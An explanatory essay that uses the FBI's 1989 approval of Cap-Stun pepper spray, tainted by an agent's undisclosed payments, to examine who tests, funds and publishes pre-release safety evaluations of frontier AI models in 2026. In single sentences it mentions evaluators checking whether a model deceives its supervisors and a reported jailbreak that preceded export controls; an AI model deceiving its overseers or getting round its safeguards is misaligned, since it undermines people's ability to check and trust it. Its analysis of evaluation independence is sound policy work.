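# Who tests, who pays and who publishes: the FBI pepper-spray approval and independent safety evaluation of AI systems before release

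## How a safety test leads to a decision, and where it can be compromised

Independent safety evaluation is the testing or review of a product by people who are not employed by its maker or paid by it for a result, and who decide for themselves what to test and publish. It gives buyers, regulators and the public an assessment of the product's dangers that does not rely only on the maker's word. Governments have long required outside review of medicines. Such review is less consistent for police weapons and only a few years old for advanced AI models.

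In 1989 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) adopted a pepper spray, Cap-Stun, on the recommendation of one of its own agents, whose wife's company was taking money from the seller. Nine years later a study for the European Parliament recommended that independent researchers do the safety research on such chemicals and publish it before any government authorises their use, and that governments judge the chemicals by the standards they use for drugs. Legislators and researchers now make similar demands of the companies that build advanced AI models. It is an open question how far these rules suit AI models, whose abilities even their developers discover partly by testing.

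### From product to use

A maker gives a product, or a sample of it, to a tester, who runs tests and writes a report. Someone reads the report and decides whether people may sell or use the product. Many more people then rely on that decision, including the officer who carries the spray, the person it hits, and the patient who swallows the pill. Hardly any of them read the report. They take the approval as a sign that someone competent examined the product. Other institutions do the same, so they can adopt one agency's approval without anyone there testing the product.

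One organisation can fill several of these roles. A police force may test a weapon, approve it and then carry it. The company that trains an AI model (its developer) often also tests it, writes the report and decides whether to release it. Combining the roles removes chances for someone else to catch a mistake, though it does not in itself make the verdict wrong.

A person judging a product has a conflict of interest if they stand to gain from the verdict, whether or not this changes their judgment. If a tester owns shares in the manufacturer, a reader who has only the report cannot tell whether the tester was honest. People who write conflict-of-interest rules therefore mostly regulate testers' circumstances, which they can check, rather than their motives.

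A tester who accepts no fee but needs the maker's permission to publish is not independent in the sense used here. A tester paid the same fee whatever the finding can still be independent, but has a conflict of interest if they hope for another contract next year.

Authorisation is a decision that a product may be used or sold, made by a body with the power to refuse. Even a thorough review is only advice if the reviewing body cannot refuse. Publication means putting the methods and results where people other than the maker, the tester and the decision-maker can read them. Publishing before the decision lets outsiders object while they might still change it, whereas publishing afterwards only lets them find out what went wrong. Redaction, the removal of material from a report before publication, is sometimes justified, for example when the material could help someone carry out an attack,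 but readers then have to trust whoever removed it.

### Four separate faults

Critics of a safety test often run together four complaints that have different causes and need different cures:

- The maker pays the tester.
- The tester lacks the skill or the access to find the danger.
- Somebody withholds the results.
- The decision-maker has the results and ignores them.

Suppose a company makes a disinfectant fog for classrooms, and a town's school board must decide whether to buy it. At the recommended dose the fog sets off asthma attacks in some children.

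A conflict of interest can exist without doing harm. For example, the company might pay a good laboratory, give it the full formula and leave it free to publish. The laboratory then finds the attacks and publishes the figures, and the board rejects the product.

Or the town might pay, and choose a university chemist with no tie to the company. The chemist checks that the fog kills bacteria and does not stain the desks, but knows little about lungs and never tests whether it affects breathing. The report is honest and public but omits the one point that mattered, and the board follows it and buys the product.

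If the town instead hires a lung specialist who gets the real product, the specialist discovers the attacks and the board rejects the fog. But the company supplied its sample under a confidentiality agreement, so nobody outside the board may see the report, and a neighboring town buys the fog without knowing about the attacks.

Finally, the specialist might be free to publish everything, but the board might still buy the fog because it has already promised parents that the schools will reopen on Monday.

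Public funding would not have helped the town whose chemist did not think of lungs, or the one whose board had promised to reopen. A duty to publish would have saved only the neighbouring town. In practice, the faults make one another more likely, which is partly why people confuse them. A tester who wants another contract may be slow to ask for a better sample, and officials find it easier to ignore a report that no one else has read. Money can also influence the outcome before any test begins. A maker that hires its own laboratory can pick the one whose usual methods are least likely to find problems, even if nobody there distorts the results.

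A tester's conflict of interest is a reason to want a second test by someone without one, but it does not show that the verdict is false. A tester with no conflict may still have tested for the wrong things.

### The same steps for an AI model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, uses the term for models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and points out that this benchmark moves. The US government has a narrower category, "covered frontier models". Under Executive Order 14409, signed by President Trump on 2 June 2026 and published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models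 qualify, based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities, such as skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. A frontier model whose main danger lay in biology could therefore fall outside the official category.

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its release. Testers may have the model try to break into a simulated company network, measure how much it could help someone make a pathogen, or look for signs that it deceives the people supervising it. "Before release" can refer to several points, because a developer may use a new model internally for some time, then give it to a few chosen partners, and only later open it to the public. The voluntary arrangement in the June order gives the government access for up to 30 days before the developer passes a model to other "trusted partners". That can be well before the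 public gets the model, but the company may have started using it internally even earlier.

The system card is the closest equivalent to the laboratory's report. It describes the tests done on a model and their results. The developer writes it, even when it includes findings by outsiders, and usually publishes it on the day of release, after deciding to release the model.

Both the developer's own staff and outside evaluators test the model. The staff know it best and have the most access to it, but they work for the company that wants to sell it. Outside groups, such as the non-profit METR, do not work for the developer, but they see only what it agrees to show them. The developer also pays some outside evaluators. In December 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month,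 according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

Government institutes are the third kind. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is part of the Commerce Department and was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have let the American centre test models before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a policy group that favours this voluntary arrangement over new legislation. The Congressional Research Service observed in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*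 (2026) that the agreements did not provide for telling the public about the testing and left out some frontier developers.

A government institute does not depend on developers' fees, but it has superiors whom it may have reason to please. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials at the American centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The headline of PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) included the phrase "independence concerns".

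### Whether anyone must authorise a release

As of December 2026, no US federal statute requires a developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model. The June order offers a voluntary review and expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The administration has nevertheless held models back, and a developer that ignored its wishes would be taking a real risk.

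The risk became plain on 12 June, ten days after the order, when the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a commentary in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, called the decision arbitrary. The decision apparently followed a report from Amazon of a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards), without a formal testing process or agreed threshold. Decision-makers can ignore a test, as the school board in the example did, or act without a proper one, as officials did here on Transformer's account.

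Two weeks later, OpenAI restricted the release of a new model, GPT-5.6, at the administration's request. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). By 1 July, the White House had cleared both Anthropic models after a cyber review (Ticong, *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*, 2026). OpenAI received approval for a broad launch about a week later.

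Sources disagree about whether this amounts to authorisation. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reproduces a July CNBC story in which a White House official said that the White House does not approve releases by private companies. A June article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully demand permits without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. The Center for American Progress argues that the legal form matters less than the example made of Anthropic, which threatens every later developer. If authorisation means the power to refuse a release, the think tank's view fits the summer of 2026 better, because the government did keep models from the public, though that power may not survive a developer's lawsuit.

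The standards behind these decisions are also hard to examine. The administration finalised its framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covers. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent sources.) One bill before Congress in December would legally require approval before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes this as "in effect formalizing" what the administration already does.

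### What to ask of each case

The same questions apply to a spray, a drug or an AI model:

- Who pays the tester, and could a different verdict cost the tester money or future work?
- Who chooses the tests? A maker that sets the questions can get a favourable report out of a perfectly honest laboratory.
- What may the tester see and use? For an AI model this access may extend to the released product only, or to a version without safeguards, the model's internals, or company records.
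- Who can stop publication, delay it or cut parts of the report?
- Who decides, and does that person or body have the power to refuse?

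## The FBI's approval of Cap-Stun pepper spray

### The product and its seller

The active ingredient of pepper spray is oleoresin capsicum (OC), an oily chilli extract that forces the eyes shut and inflames the airways. American letter carriers used it against dogs in the 1960s. Police at the time carried Mace, which contained a synthetic tear gas called CN. Mace lost favour as doctors reported blistered skin and scarred eyes.

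*Oleoresin Capsicum* (Keel and Walters, 2023) uses court files and old newspapers to tell the history of Cap-Stun. Gardner and Geraldine Whitcomb founded the Florida company Luckey Police Products in 1977 and began selling Cap-Stun in 1982. The spray was oleoresin capsicum (OC), a pepper extract, in isopropyl alcohol, and some canisters fitted on a key ring. Hikers and nervous city dwellers bought it, but the Whitcombs had only uneven success in winning the large police contracts they wanted. The FBI became interested in the spray in 1987.

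That year the bureau appointed Special Agent Thomas W. W. Ward director of its Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Program. Keel and Walters argue that the FBI had its own reasons to want OC to succeed. Police were used to carrying a spray and would not give it up, and a pepper extract sounded safer than Mace. If Keel and Walters are right, the FBI would hardly have been a neutral judge even without payments.

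### What the FBI tested

The Firearms Training Unit at the FBI Academy in Quantico, Virginia, wrote the FBI's nine-page research paper, *Chemical Agent Research: Oleoresin Capsicum*. The paper is still available because Faulkner, an official at the National Institute of Corrections, reprinted it in *Chemical Agent Instructor's Manual*, a training binder for staff who supervise offenders. Neither Ward's name nor Cap-Stun's appears in the text.

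The unit began with existing studies. The Army's chemical research centre at Aberdeen Proving Ground, Maryland, supplied published experiments in which scientists had fed capsicum to animals, injected it, dropped it into their eyes or put it on their skin. The centre had no studies in which animals breathed OC as a mist in an enclosed space, which is roughly what happens to someone police spray indoors. Researchers had worked out a median lethal dose, the exposure that kills half of those who receive it, for CN and for CS, another synthetic tear gas. The Army had no such figure for OC, and no studies of cancer or genetic damage.

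The unit next consulted three chemists, two of whom worked for the FBI. They expected no long-term risk because OC comes from cayenne pepper, which people eat and use in medicines. They added that a natural extract would not be subject to many of the government rules that applied to synthetic agents. But the effects of swallowing a substance are a poor guide to the effects of inhaling it, and the unit had just learned that the Army had no animal research on inhaling OC.

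Two of the largest manufacturers, which the unit did not name, told it they had sold more than 505,000 OC devices since 1977. The unit also said it knew of no lawsuits over the use of OC.

In the experiments on people that followed, between July 1987 and May 1989, 59 subjects took a burst of spray directly in the face, at strengths from 1 to 5 per cent. All had inflamed airways. Six temporarily lost control of their upper-body movements, and four felt sick. The subjects' breathing appeared normal again within two minutes of each test, and they could see properly two to five minutes after washing.

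In a second series, from November 1987 to July 1989, 899 people stood in enclosed spaces while aerosol grenades released OC around them. Most stayed for 10 to 20 seconds and a few for 45. They coughed, retched and gasped, and some could not speak. Medical help was available in both series, but nobody needed more than fresh air, soap and water and, in a few cases, ice.

Finally, the unit sent questionnaires to 39 police agencies and three correctional institutions that already used OC. None reported a medical problem, but 27 of the 42 had used it no more than five times in two years. One agency reported that a frequent drug user holding off three officers with the head of a pitchfork showed no reaction to the spray.

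These tests are good evidence that OC disables most people within seconds and that they soon recover, but much weaker evidence about rare, serious harm. By a common statistical rule of thumb, a test on 59 people that finds no serious injury cannot rule out a true rate as high as about one in 20, and a test on 899 people cannot rule out about one in 300. The Kansas City police alone averaged some 800 uses a year in the early 1990s, according to *Oleoresin Capsicum* (1994), a bulletin from the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm. At a rate of one in 300, the Kansas City police could have seriously injured two or three people a year without contradicting the FBI's results.

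The calculation also assumes that the volunteers resembled the people police arrest. The unit published nothing about the volunteers' age or health, and described no examinations after the day of the test. It did not try the spray on people who had been running or fighting, or who then lay handcuffed on their stomachs. A careful reader could have noticed these gaps in 1989 without knowing anything about Ward's finances.

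The unit also contradicted itself in a second booklet, which Faulkner reprinted as well. There it announced that the FBI had approved OC for its agents, and reported that 828 people had been sprayed with hand-held devices between July 1987 and May 1989. The first report gives 59 for the same months and the same kind of device. The unit also changed its account of the man with the pitchfork, leaving out his drug use and writing that "no unusual circumstances" had prevented the spray from working. It stated that none of the people tested had suffered long-term effects, but it didn't describe looking for any in either document.

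### How the approval spread

The FBI first bought Cap-Stun in November 1989, according to the US Office of Government Ethics, which oversees conflict-of-interest rules for federal officials. Ward's memorandum summarising the research, written at about the same time, circulated widely among police that year. Keel and Walters found that Luckey had contracts with more than a thousand police departments by the end of 1990. The Californian news outlet MetroActive described Ward as a zealous salesman who urged federal, state and local agencies to buy OC, and Cap-Stun in particular, and told them it was completely safe.

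As the research spread, its caveats were left out. In the same binder as the pitchfork story, Faulkner told probation and parole agencies that a 5 per cent solution was "100% effective" against people under the influence of drugs. Faulkner also wrote that OC had no known toxicity, right after noting that hardly anyone had studied whether it caused cancer. A police officer from Arlington County, Virginia, who trained probation officers in Philadelphia in December 1990, listed the FBI research and Luckey itself among the lesson's references.

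The FBI's name reassured police elsewhere. Clede's *Oleoresin Capsicum* (1992) reported the FBI's tests to readers of a police trade magazine when sixteen companies were already making the spray. In Fullerton, California, an officer defended the spray in 1993 by likening it to eating a hot pepper, and the Los Angeles Times' *Eyes Have It in Vote on Repellent* added that the FBI had used it since the mid-1980s, a date several years too early. The approval also appears in police training. The LAPD's *Chemical Agent T257* (2022) gives recruits a chronology that runs from Luckey's introduction of OC in 1982 to the FBI's approval in 1989 and California's legalisation of it for police in 1992.

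Manufacturers also relied on the FBI's 1989 study as proof of safety. Researchers at PPCT, a company that trains police in the use of force, asked sixteen manufacturers about their medical studies. According to Prison Legal News' *Pepper Spray Report*, none returned the questionnaire or supplied medical documents, and they cited the FBI study instead. This reasoning was circular, because the FBI had counted the manufacturers' sales as a sign of safety.

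The National Institute of Justice acknowledged at the start of its 1994 bulletin that objective data on OC were lacking, yet it listed the opinion of the FBI's chemists and the clean record of the 42 agencies among the spray's benefits. In the same bulletin John Granfield, a program manager at the International Association of Chiefs of Police, called most of the information anecdotal and said that "no government or consumer agencies have done any tests". Taken literally, this was wrong, because the FBI had exposed hundreds of people to OC. Granfield either had not heard of the FBI's work or did not count it as testing.

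Two months later the FBI's monthly police magazine printed an article by a sheriff's deputy from Washington State, who urged forces to adopt pepper spray but mentioned one death in which a coroner had named the spray as a significant factor (FBI, 1994). The magazine carried a standard notice that contributors' opinions were not FBI endorsements, but a police chief who received the magazine from the bureau might not have given the notice much weight.

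The first public problem with Cap-Stun was its flammability. In August 1990 New York police sprayed a 14-year-old boy heavily with it in a Brooklyn bathroom and then used an electric stun device on him. The alcohol in the spray caught fire and burned his face and arms. The unit had not tested for this, although a checklist directly after the FBI's nine pages in Faulkner's binder lists the flammability of alcohol as a point to consider when choosing a device. The New York police returned their order and bought a rival spray without isopropyl alcohol, and other forces cancelled contracts. In 1991 Luckey handed control of the Cap-Stun brand to Zarc International, a company that had been marketing it abroad.

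### The Army's warning in 1993

Four years after the FBI approved Cap-Stun, Army scientists at Aberdeen reviewed the published research on capsaicin, the compound that makes chillies hot, and reached a much less favourable conclusion. The political blog Crooks and Liars quotes them as saying that pepper spray could cause mutations and cancer, allergic sensitisation, damage to the heart, lungs and nerves, and possibly death.

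According to the same blog, the spray won wide approval "despite the reservations of the U.S. military scientists" after FBI tests in 1991. This account confuses the order of events. The FBI finished its published tests in July 1989 and approved OC the same year, so Ward cannot have overridden a warning that the Army wrote in 1993. Ward did know from Aberdeen that crucial data were missing. Police forces that first bought the spray after 1993, however, did so when the warning already existed.

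The strength of the warning became an issue in a labour dispute. The Immigration and Naturalization Service wanted to spray border patrol agents once during training before letting them carry Cap-Stun. Their union objected, saying that, according to the Army report, OC might have caused the deaths of 14 people in police custody. The Federal Service Impasses Panel's *Decision and Order* of February 1999 settled the matter in the employer's favour. The panel found that the report relied on experiments in which researchers had put OC into animals' veins, arteries or stomachs. The evidence on cancer came from feeding experiments. On Cap-Stun itself, the Army scientists had written that there seemed to be no data on the chronic effects of overexposure.

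The FBI attacked the report on similar grounds. Its General Counsel relayed an FBI toxicologist's view that the underlying studies used high or repeated doses and that the authors had not examined their sources critically. The objection about doses is fair, because a dose in the bloodstream is very different from a second of mist in the face. But the FBI's own reassurance had the same weakness, because its chemists had argued from the use of peppers in food and medicine. Neither they nor the Army's scientists, who argued from feeding and injection, had the inhalation studies that would have settled the question.

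### The payments and the guilty plea

While police forces were signing contracts with Luckey, payments were going to Teynham Designs, a company that Ward's wife owned. The Office of Government Ethics records payments of about $5,000 a month from December 1989 to December 1990, totalling $57,500. On 15 February 1996 Ward pleaded guilty to violating 18 U.S.C. 208(a), and the court later sentenced him to two months' incarceration and three years' supervised release. Keel and Walters note that the Whitcombs and their associates faced no legal consequences.

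Ward pleaded guilty to violating section 208(a), although many accounts call what he did bribery. Section 208(a) forbids federal employees to take part, personally and substantially, in a government matter in which they know that they, their spouse or certain other connected people have a financial interest. Giving advice or making a recommendation is enough to count as taking part. To convict an official of bribery, a prosecutor has to prove a corrupt exchange, in which the official takes or agrees to take something of value in return for being influenced in an official act. Under section 208(a), the prosecutor does not have to prove such an exchange, or show that the money changed the advice or that the advice was bad.

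The plea therefore proves a conflict of interest but not a bargain. There could still have been one, since defendants and prosecutors often settle on the lesser of several possible charges, and Ward had cooperated with the investigation.

### Did the money buy the approval?

The published accounts disagree about the sum Ward took, the offence and how he left the FBI. The European Parliament study of 1998 describes a $57,000 bribe from a manufacturer and calls the product Zarc's. Zarc did control the brand by 1998, but Luckey sold it when the FBI did its tests. *The Corrupt Origins and Hidden Dangers of Pepper Spray (OC) Use* (Casual_Obs, 2011) quotes at length from a 1996 San Francisco newspaper report, which also gives the sum as $57,000 but describes the crime as accepting an "illegal gift". According to that report, the FBI fired Ward. In MetroActive's version, Ward resigned after taking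 "nearly $600,000", which is about ten times the sum in the other accounts and looks like a misplaced digit.

The timing of the payments matters more than their size. By the ethics office's dates, the first payment reached Teynham Designs about five months after the tests ended and a month after the FBI's first purchase. But Keel and Walters, relying on a sworn statement by Ward, place what they call a bribery scheme in 1987 to 1989, which would cover the whole period of the tests. The San Francisco newspaper implied something similar by reporting that Ward had failed to disclose the money at the time of the study.

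These versions are partly compatible, because Luckey might have promised the money in 1987 and begun paying after the FBI bought the spray. But a scheme that ended in 1989 would not include any of the payments that the ethics office dates to 1990, so at least one account is incomplete.

The ethics office is the better source for the dates of the payments, because its record includes the payee, the monthly rate and the first and last months. If those dates are right, nobody has shown that the approval was given in return for money. It is still reasonable to suspect an earlier promise of payment, and the best evidence for one is Ward's sworn statement, if Keel and Walters have read it correctly.

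The payments may instead have been meant to keep the FBI's expert friendly, which fits the dates at least as well. They fell mostly in 1990, when Luckey was using the FBI's research to sell to police forces across the country and had good reason to want the expert's goodwill, even if his original verdict had been honest. Section 208(a) would then apply most naturally to whatever Ward did for the FBI about Cap-Stun that year. The difference hardly mattered to the police chiefs buying the spray, because either way the man whose judgment they relied on had an undisclosed interest in their orders.

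Ward's government salary did not stop a seller from paying his wife. Police forces could easily have thought the tests were independent, because Ward was a public official, the tests took place at a government academy, and Luckey did not employ the testers or, as far as anyone outside knew, pay them. The FBI was also the customer, and it did not have to satisfy any outside body before approving the spray for its own agents. Requiring public laboratories to do such tests would have changed nothing here. If Ward had been required to disclose his household's income from weapons companies, and someone had checked, the payments might have been exposed while forces were still deciding what to buy.

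### After the plea

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had been campaigning about pepper spray before the plea. Its Southern California branch counted 26 people who died after police sprayed them between January 1993 and June 1995. The count does not establish that the spray caused the deaths. The branch also obtained an internal memo from the largest supplier of the spray to Californian police. The memo warned of serious health risks from anything longer than a single one-second burst, and some of the FBI's subjects had been sprayed for three seconds.

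After the plea, the ACLU asked Attorney General Janet Reno to rescind every study that Ward had tainted and to warn police departments not to rely on the FBI's research, according to *Copwatch Report* (1996), the newsletter of Berkeley Copwatch, a volunteer group that monitors the police. The newsletter also reported that FBI officials were trying to find out how badly Ward had distorted the studies.

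On the day of the sentencing, the FBI still defended the core of the research but acknowledged that pepper spray "should only be used by persons in generally good health", as quoted in Portland Copwatch's *Pepper Spray and U*. Taken literally, the phrase refers to the officer using the spray. If the FBI meant the people being sprayed, this was a large concession, because an officer in a struggle cannot find out whether a stranger has asthma. The FBI's chemists had given no such warning in 1989.

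In Berkeley, Copwatch petitioned the city's Police Review Commission to ban the spray. Ward had already pleaded guilty when a police captain, Doran, responded by citing the FBI's studies. "We're pretty comfortable that it's not harmful to human beings," Doran said. The commission recommended that the police suspend use of the spray, and the police refused. San Francisco's police had no plans to give it up either. In Los Angeles, the ACLU asked the Police Commission for a moratorium. The commission declined, but voted to ask the Justice Department and the state attorney general to study the spray's effectiveness and side effects, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., State Asked to Study Pepper Spray* reported.

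By then the police had little practical reason to revisit the FBI's approval. They had bought the canisters, trained their officers and used the spray for years, and could cite that experience instead of the original tests. The immigration service cited such experience before the labour panel in 1998, arguing that Zarc, the FBI, the Marshals Service and the federal training centre had exposed about 9,000 people to Cap-Stun during training without one documented long-term injury. The panel accepted that the spray was safe for its intended purposes. It ordered border patrol agents who wanted to carry Cap-Stun to be exposed to it once, and told the immigration service to share any new studies with the union promptly.

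## What later studies of pepper spray and the Taser found, and who paid for them

Ward's guilty plea discredited the FBI's tests but did not show whether the FBI was wrong about the spray. Finding out required further studies, which several groups carried out, some before the plea and some after. The National Institute of Justice, which belonged to the same department as the FBI and ran a programme to develop less-than-lethal weapons, paid for most of this work. The researchers therefore did not depend on a manufacturer, but their funder had a stake in such weapons.

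### Deaths after spraying and deaths from spraying

By June 1995 reporters had counted 61 people since 1990 who died after police arrested and sprayed them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Cloud Around Pepper Spray*. The ACLU counted 26 in California alone. Both counts cover deaths after spraying, whether or not the spray caused them. People whom police spray have often been fighting, and many are drunk or on drugs. Officers may then hold them face down in handcuffs. Some people die in such struggles when nobody uses spray, so the counts cannot show how many of the dead would have lived without it. Arrests differ too much for a simple comparison of those with and without spray, and the National Institute of Justice's *The Effectiveness and Safety of Pepper Spray* (2003) concludes that nobody could collect enough near-identical ones.

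Some writers blurred the distinction between deaths that followed spraying and deaths the spray contributed to. Prison Legal News' *Pepper Spray Madness* gave almost the same total, 60 deaths since 1990, but described the spray as "a contributing factor" in all of them. The Los Angeles Times' *No Police Blame Seen in Man's Death* (1996) linked the spray to more than two dozen deaths in California. The story was about Carter, a 280-pound man. The county medical examiner had just attributed his death to an abnormal heart rate and too little oxygen in the blood, not to the spray.

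The counts do give a rough upper limit on the death rate. Californian police had used the spray nearly 16,000 times by May 1995. If it caused all 26 deaths the ACLU counted, and the ACLU missed few others, the rate was about one death in 600 uses. The FBI's largest experiment, with 899 people, was too small to rule out even a rate that high.

### The police chiefs' review

The International Association of Chiefs of Police (IACP) did the first case-by-case review of the deaths, under the auspices of the National Institute of Justice. In *Pepper Spray and In-Custody Deaths*, Granfield, Onnen and Petty (1994) identified 30 people who died between August 1990 and December 1993 after police sprayed them. All had behaved combatively or bizarrely, and drugs or alcohol played a part. The spray had worked poorly or not at all, and officers then restrained them by other means. The reviewers concluded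 that the spray had caused none of the deaths. They blamed drugs, drug-related disease and asphyxia, particularly positional asphyxia, in which people cannot breathe properly because of how they are lying or being held. They also listed "excited delirium", a contested label for sudden death in a state of extreme agitation.

The association's members had bought the spray and would have to answer for any deaths it caused. This gave the association a conflict of interest, but unlike Ward's, it was visible to everyone.

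The conclusion became broader when the IACP repeated it in June 1995. Its *Pepper Spray Evaluation Project* (1995) stated that OC "has not caused any deaths, even among persons with pre-existing conditions". Thirty case files could not support that claim, and the same page called for clinical studies on human subjects because there were so few. At least one autopsy had already linked a death to the spray. McCauley (1994), in *OC Spray*, reported in a police magazine that Angelo Robinson had died in custody after police used the spray, and that the autopsy report gave the cause as asphyxia precipitated by it. In 1995 the Los Angeles Times' *Court Rules Police Must Carry Pepper Spray if Told* still repeated the IACP's finding of no deaths.

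The 1995 report was mainly about whether the spray worked. *Evaluation of Pepper Spray* (Edwards, Granfield and Onnen, 1997) reports that officers in Baltimore County, Maryland, sprayed 174 people between July 1993 and March 1994 and arrested 156 of them without further trouble. Fourteen suspects had minor injuries and none needed hospital treatment. These figures came from forms the officers filled in and interviews with them, and the researchers had no earlier injury figures for comparison. By the rule of thumb applied to the FBI's volunteers, 174 sprayings without a hospital case could still occur with a true rate as high as about one in 58.

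### Sixty-three more deaths

Charles Petty, a pathologist who had co-written the chiefs' review, later examined a larger set of deaths for the National Institute of Justice. Petty (2004), in *Deaths in Police Confrontations When Oleoresin Capsicum is Used*, describes collecting 73 cases with the help of police chiefs, sheriffs and medical examiners. He dropped three in which police turned out not to have used the spray and seven with too little detail. For the other 63 he compared the police accounts with the autopsies and drug tests, and sorted the deaths by cause:

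| Petty's category | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Drugs alone | 12 |
| Drugs and heart disease | 4 |
| Positional asphyxia | 7 |
| The struggle together with drugs, disease or both | 32 |
| Cases that fitted nowhere, including a man whom police had shot | 6 |
| Asthma or other disease of the airways | 2 |

In the last two cases the pathologists who did the autopsies had named the spray as a cause. One of the dead had well-established asthma. The other was a large man whom police arrested after an exchange of words in a restaurant queue. Officers fired seven to twelve bursts of spray at him, some of which missed, and he told them he could not breathe. At the police station an officer washed off the spray first, and the man was unresponsive by the time his turn came. The autopsy found inflammation in his small airways. Petty accepted that the spray could have set off a spasm there, but thought that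 lying face down in handcuffs might have killed him anyway. The National Institute of Justice counted the spray as a contributing cause in both deaths.

Petty's reasons for clearing the spray in the other 61 are weaker than the table suggests. He assumed that a death from spray would begin with a visible struggle to breathe, soon after the spraying. Only five of those files contained anything about the person's breathing beyond the fact that it stopped, and none of the five described such a struggle. But officers in a fight may not notice how someone is breathing, or may not write it down. Petty warned that some of his informants had personal stakes in the case and that their information might be biased. He also treated the lack of any record of a rapid death as evidence that the spray was not the cause, although he wrote that the time between spraying and death was impossible to estimate.

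The conclusion about the 32 mixed cases is the hardest to accept. Petty wrote that he could not convincingly separate drugs and disease from the confrontation. He also described the spray as one phase of that confrontation, so he could hardly exclude it as a cause. He concluded only that there was "no evidence" of a contribution from the spray, but the institute wrote in its summary that he had ruled the spray out. The summary also contradicts itself on the seven deaths from positional asphyxia, first excluding the spray and later saying that its precise role was impossible to determine.

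Even "drugs alone" may be an overconfident conclusion. Nine of those 12 people had taken cocaine, and *Capsaicin, an active ingredient in pepper sprays, increases the lethality of cocaine* (Mendelson, Tolliver and colleagues, 2009) reported an interaction that Petty had not considered. Because of that interaction, a dangerous amount of cocaine in someone's blood does not rule out the spray as a contributing cause, although the study does not show that a burst in the face delivers enough capsaicin to have this effect.

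Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, also funded by the National Institute of Justice, exposed 34 police academy recruits to pepper spray and to a placebo, then had them sit or lie hogtied. Restraint reduced the recruits' lung function, though it stayed within the normal range, and the spray did not reduce it further. Blood pressure rose by 10 to 15 per cent after the spray. This is better evidence than the FBI's, because the placebo let the researchers separate the effect of the spray from that of the restraint. But the recruits were healthy and sober, had not been fighting, and lay on a medical table. The institute acknowledged that no laboratory could reproduce a violent arrest, but still found no reason for police to stop using the spray.

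### Injuries short of death

A spray that sometimes harms people could still prevent more injuries than it causes if officers use it instead of batons. To test this, University of North Carolina researchers, again funded by the institute, compared records from three police forces before and after each adopted the spray.

| Force and date of adoption | Injuries to officers | Injuries to suspects | Complaints of excessive force |
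|---|---|---|---|
| State Highway Patrol, January 1993 | Fell from 87 in 1992 to 58 in 1993 | No data | Peaked in 1992, then fell sharply |
| Winston-Salem, April 1993 | Fell, rose, then settled at a low level | Already falling | Too little data |
| Charlotte-Mecklenburg, January 1995 | Fell at about the same rate before and after | Began to fall after adoption | Too little data |

Only three of these six comparisons suggest a benefit from the spray. The National Institute of Justice doesn't mention this difference in its opening summary, which says only that injuries and complaints declined. Complaints against the Highway Patrol averaged about four a year (94 in 24 years) and had peaked just before it adopted the spray. A force that adopts a new weapon after an unusually bad year will probably see some improvement regardless of the weapon's effect. The drop in injured officers from 87 to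 58 is more impressive, though the patrol counted only injuries for which officers had claimed compensation.

*Pepper Spray Injury Severity* covers a different group of people, those whose exposures were reported in calls to one poison control system from 2002 to 2011. Of 3,671 exposures that met the researchers' criteria, 249 (6.8 per cent) produced symptoms that suggested tissue damage and warranted a medical evaluation. More than half of the 249 involved eye injuries and about a third involved airway problems. There were no reported deaths.

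The figure of 6.8 per cent overstates the overall risk to people who are sprayed, because people rarely ring a poison centre about stinging that stops after half an hour. But the absence of deaths is only weak evidence of safety, because officers are likely to call an ambulance rather than the poison centre when someone collapses in a police van.

The odds of a more severe injury were about seven times as high in exposures during police training as in others, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3 to 18. The researchers suggested that police forces reconsider routinely spraying trainees, or at least give them goggles. In 1998, the immigration service had cited its experience with training to the labour panel as proof of safety. Its claim of no documented long-term injuries could still be true, because an injury can need a doctor and then heal. The San Diego recruits wore goggles, so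 that experiment could not have detected the most common injury in the poison-centre records.

### Did researchers assume the spray was harmless?

Keel and Walters argue that American researchers never properly tested whether pepper spray was harmless because they assumed it was. In their account, the researchers borrowed their methods from London physicians who, in the 1980s, had small numbers of people inhale capsaicin to study coughing and the airways, not to learn whether it could kill. Since nobody may test a lethal dose on people, the Americans relied on autopsies for the rest of their evidence. But the examiners had heard that the spray was non-lethal, so they looked for another cause of death and found one in the person's heart or blood. Each of these findings counted as further proof that the spray was safe.

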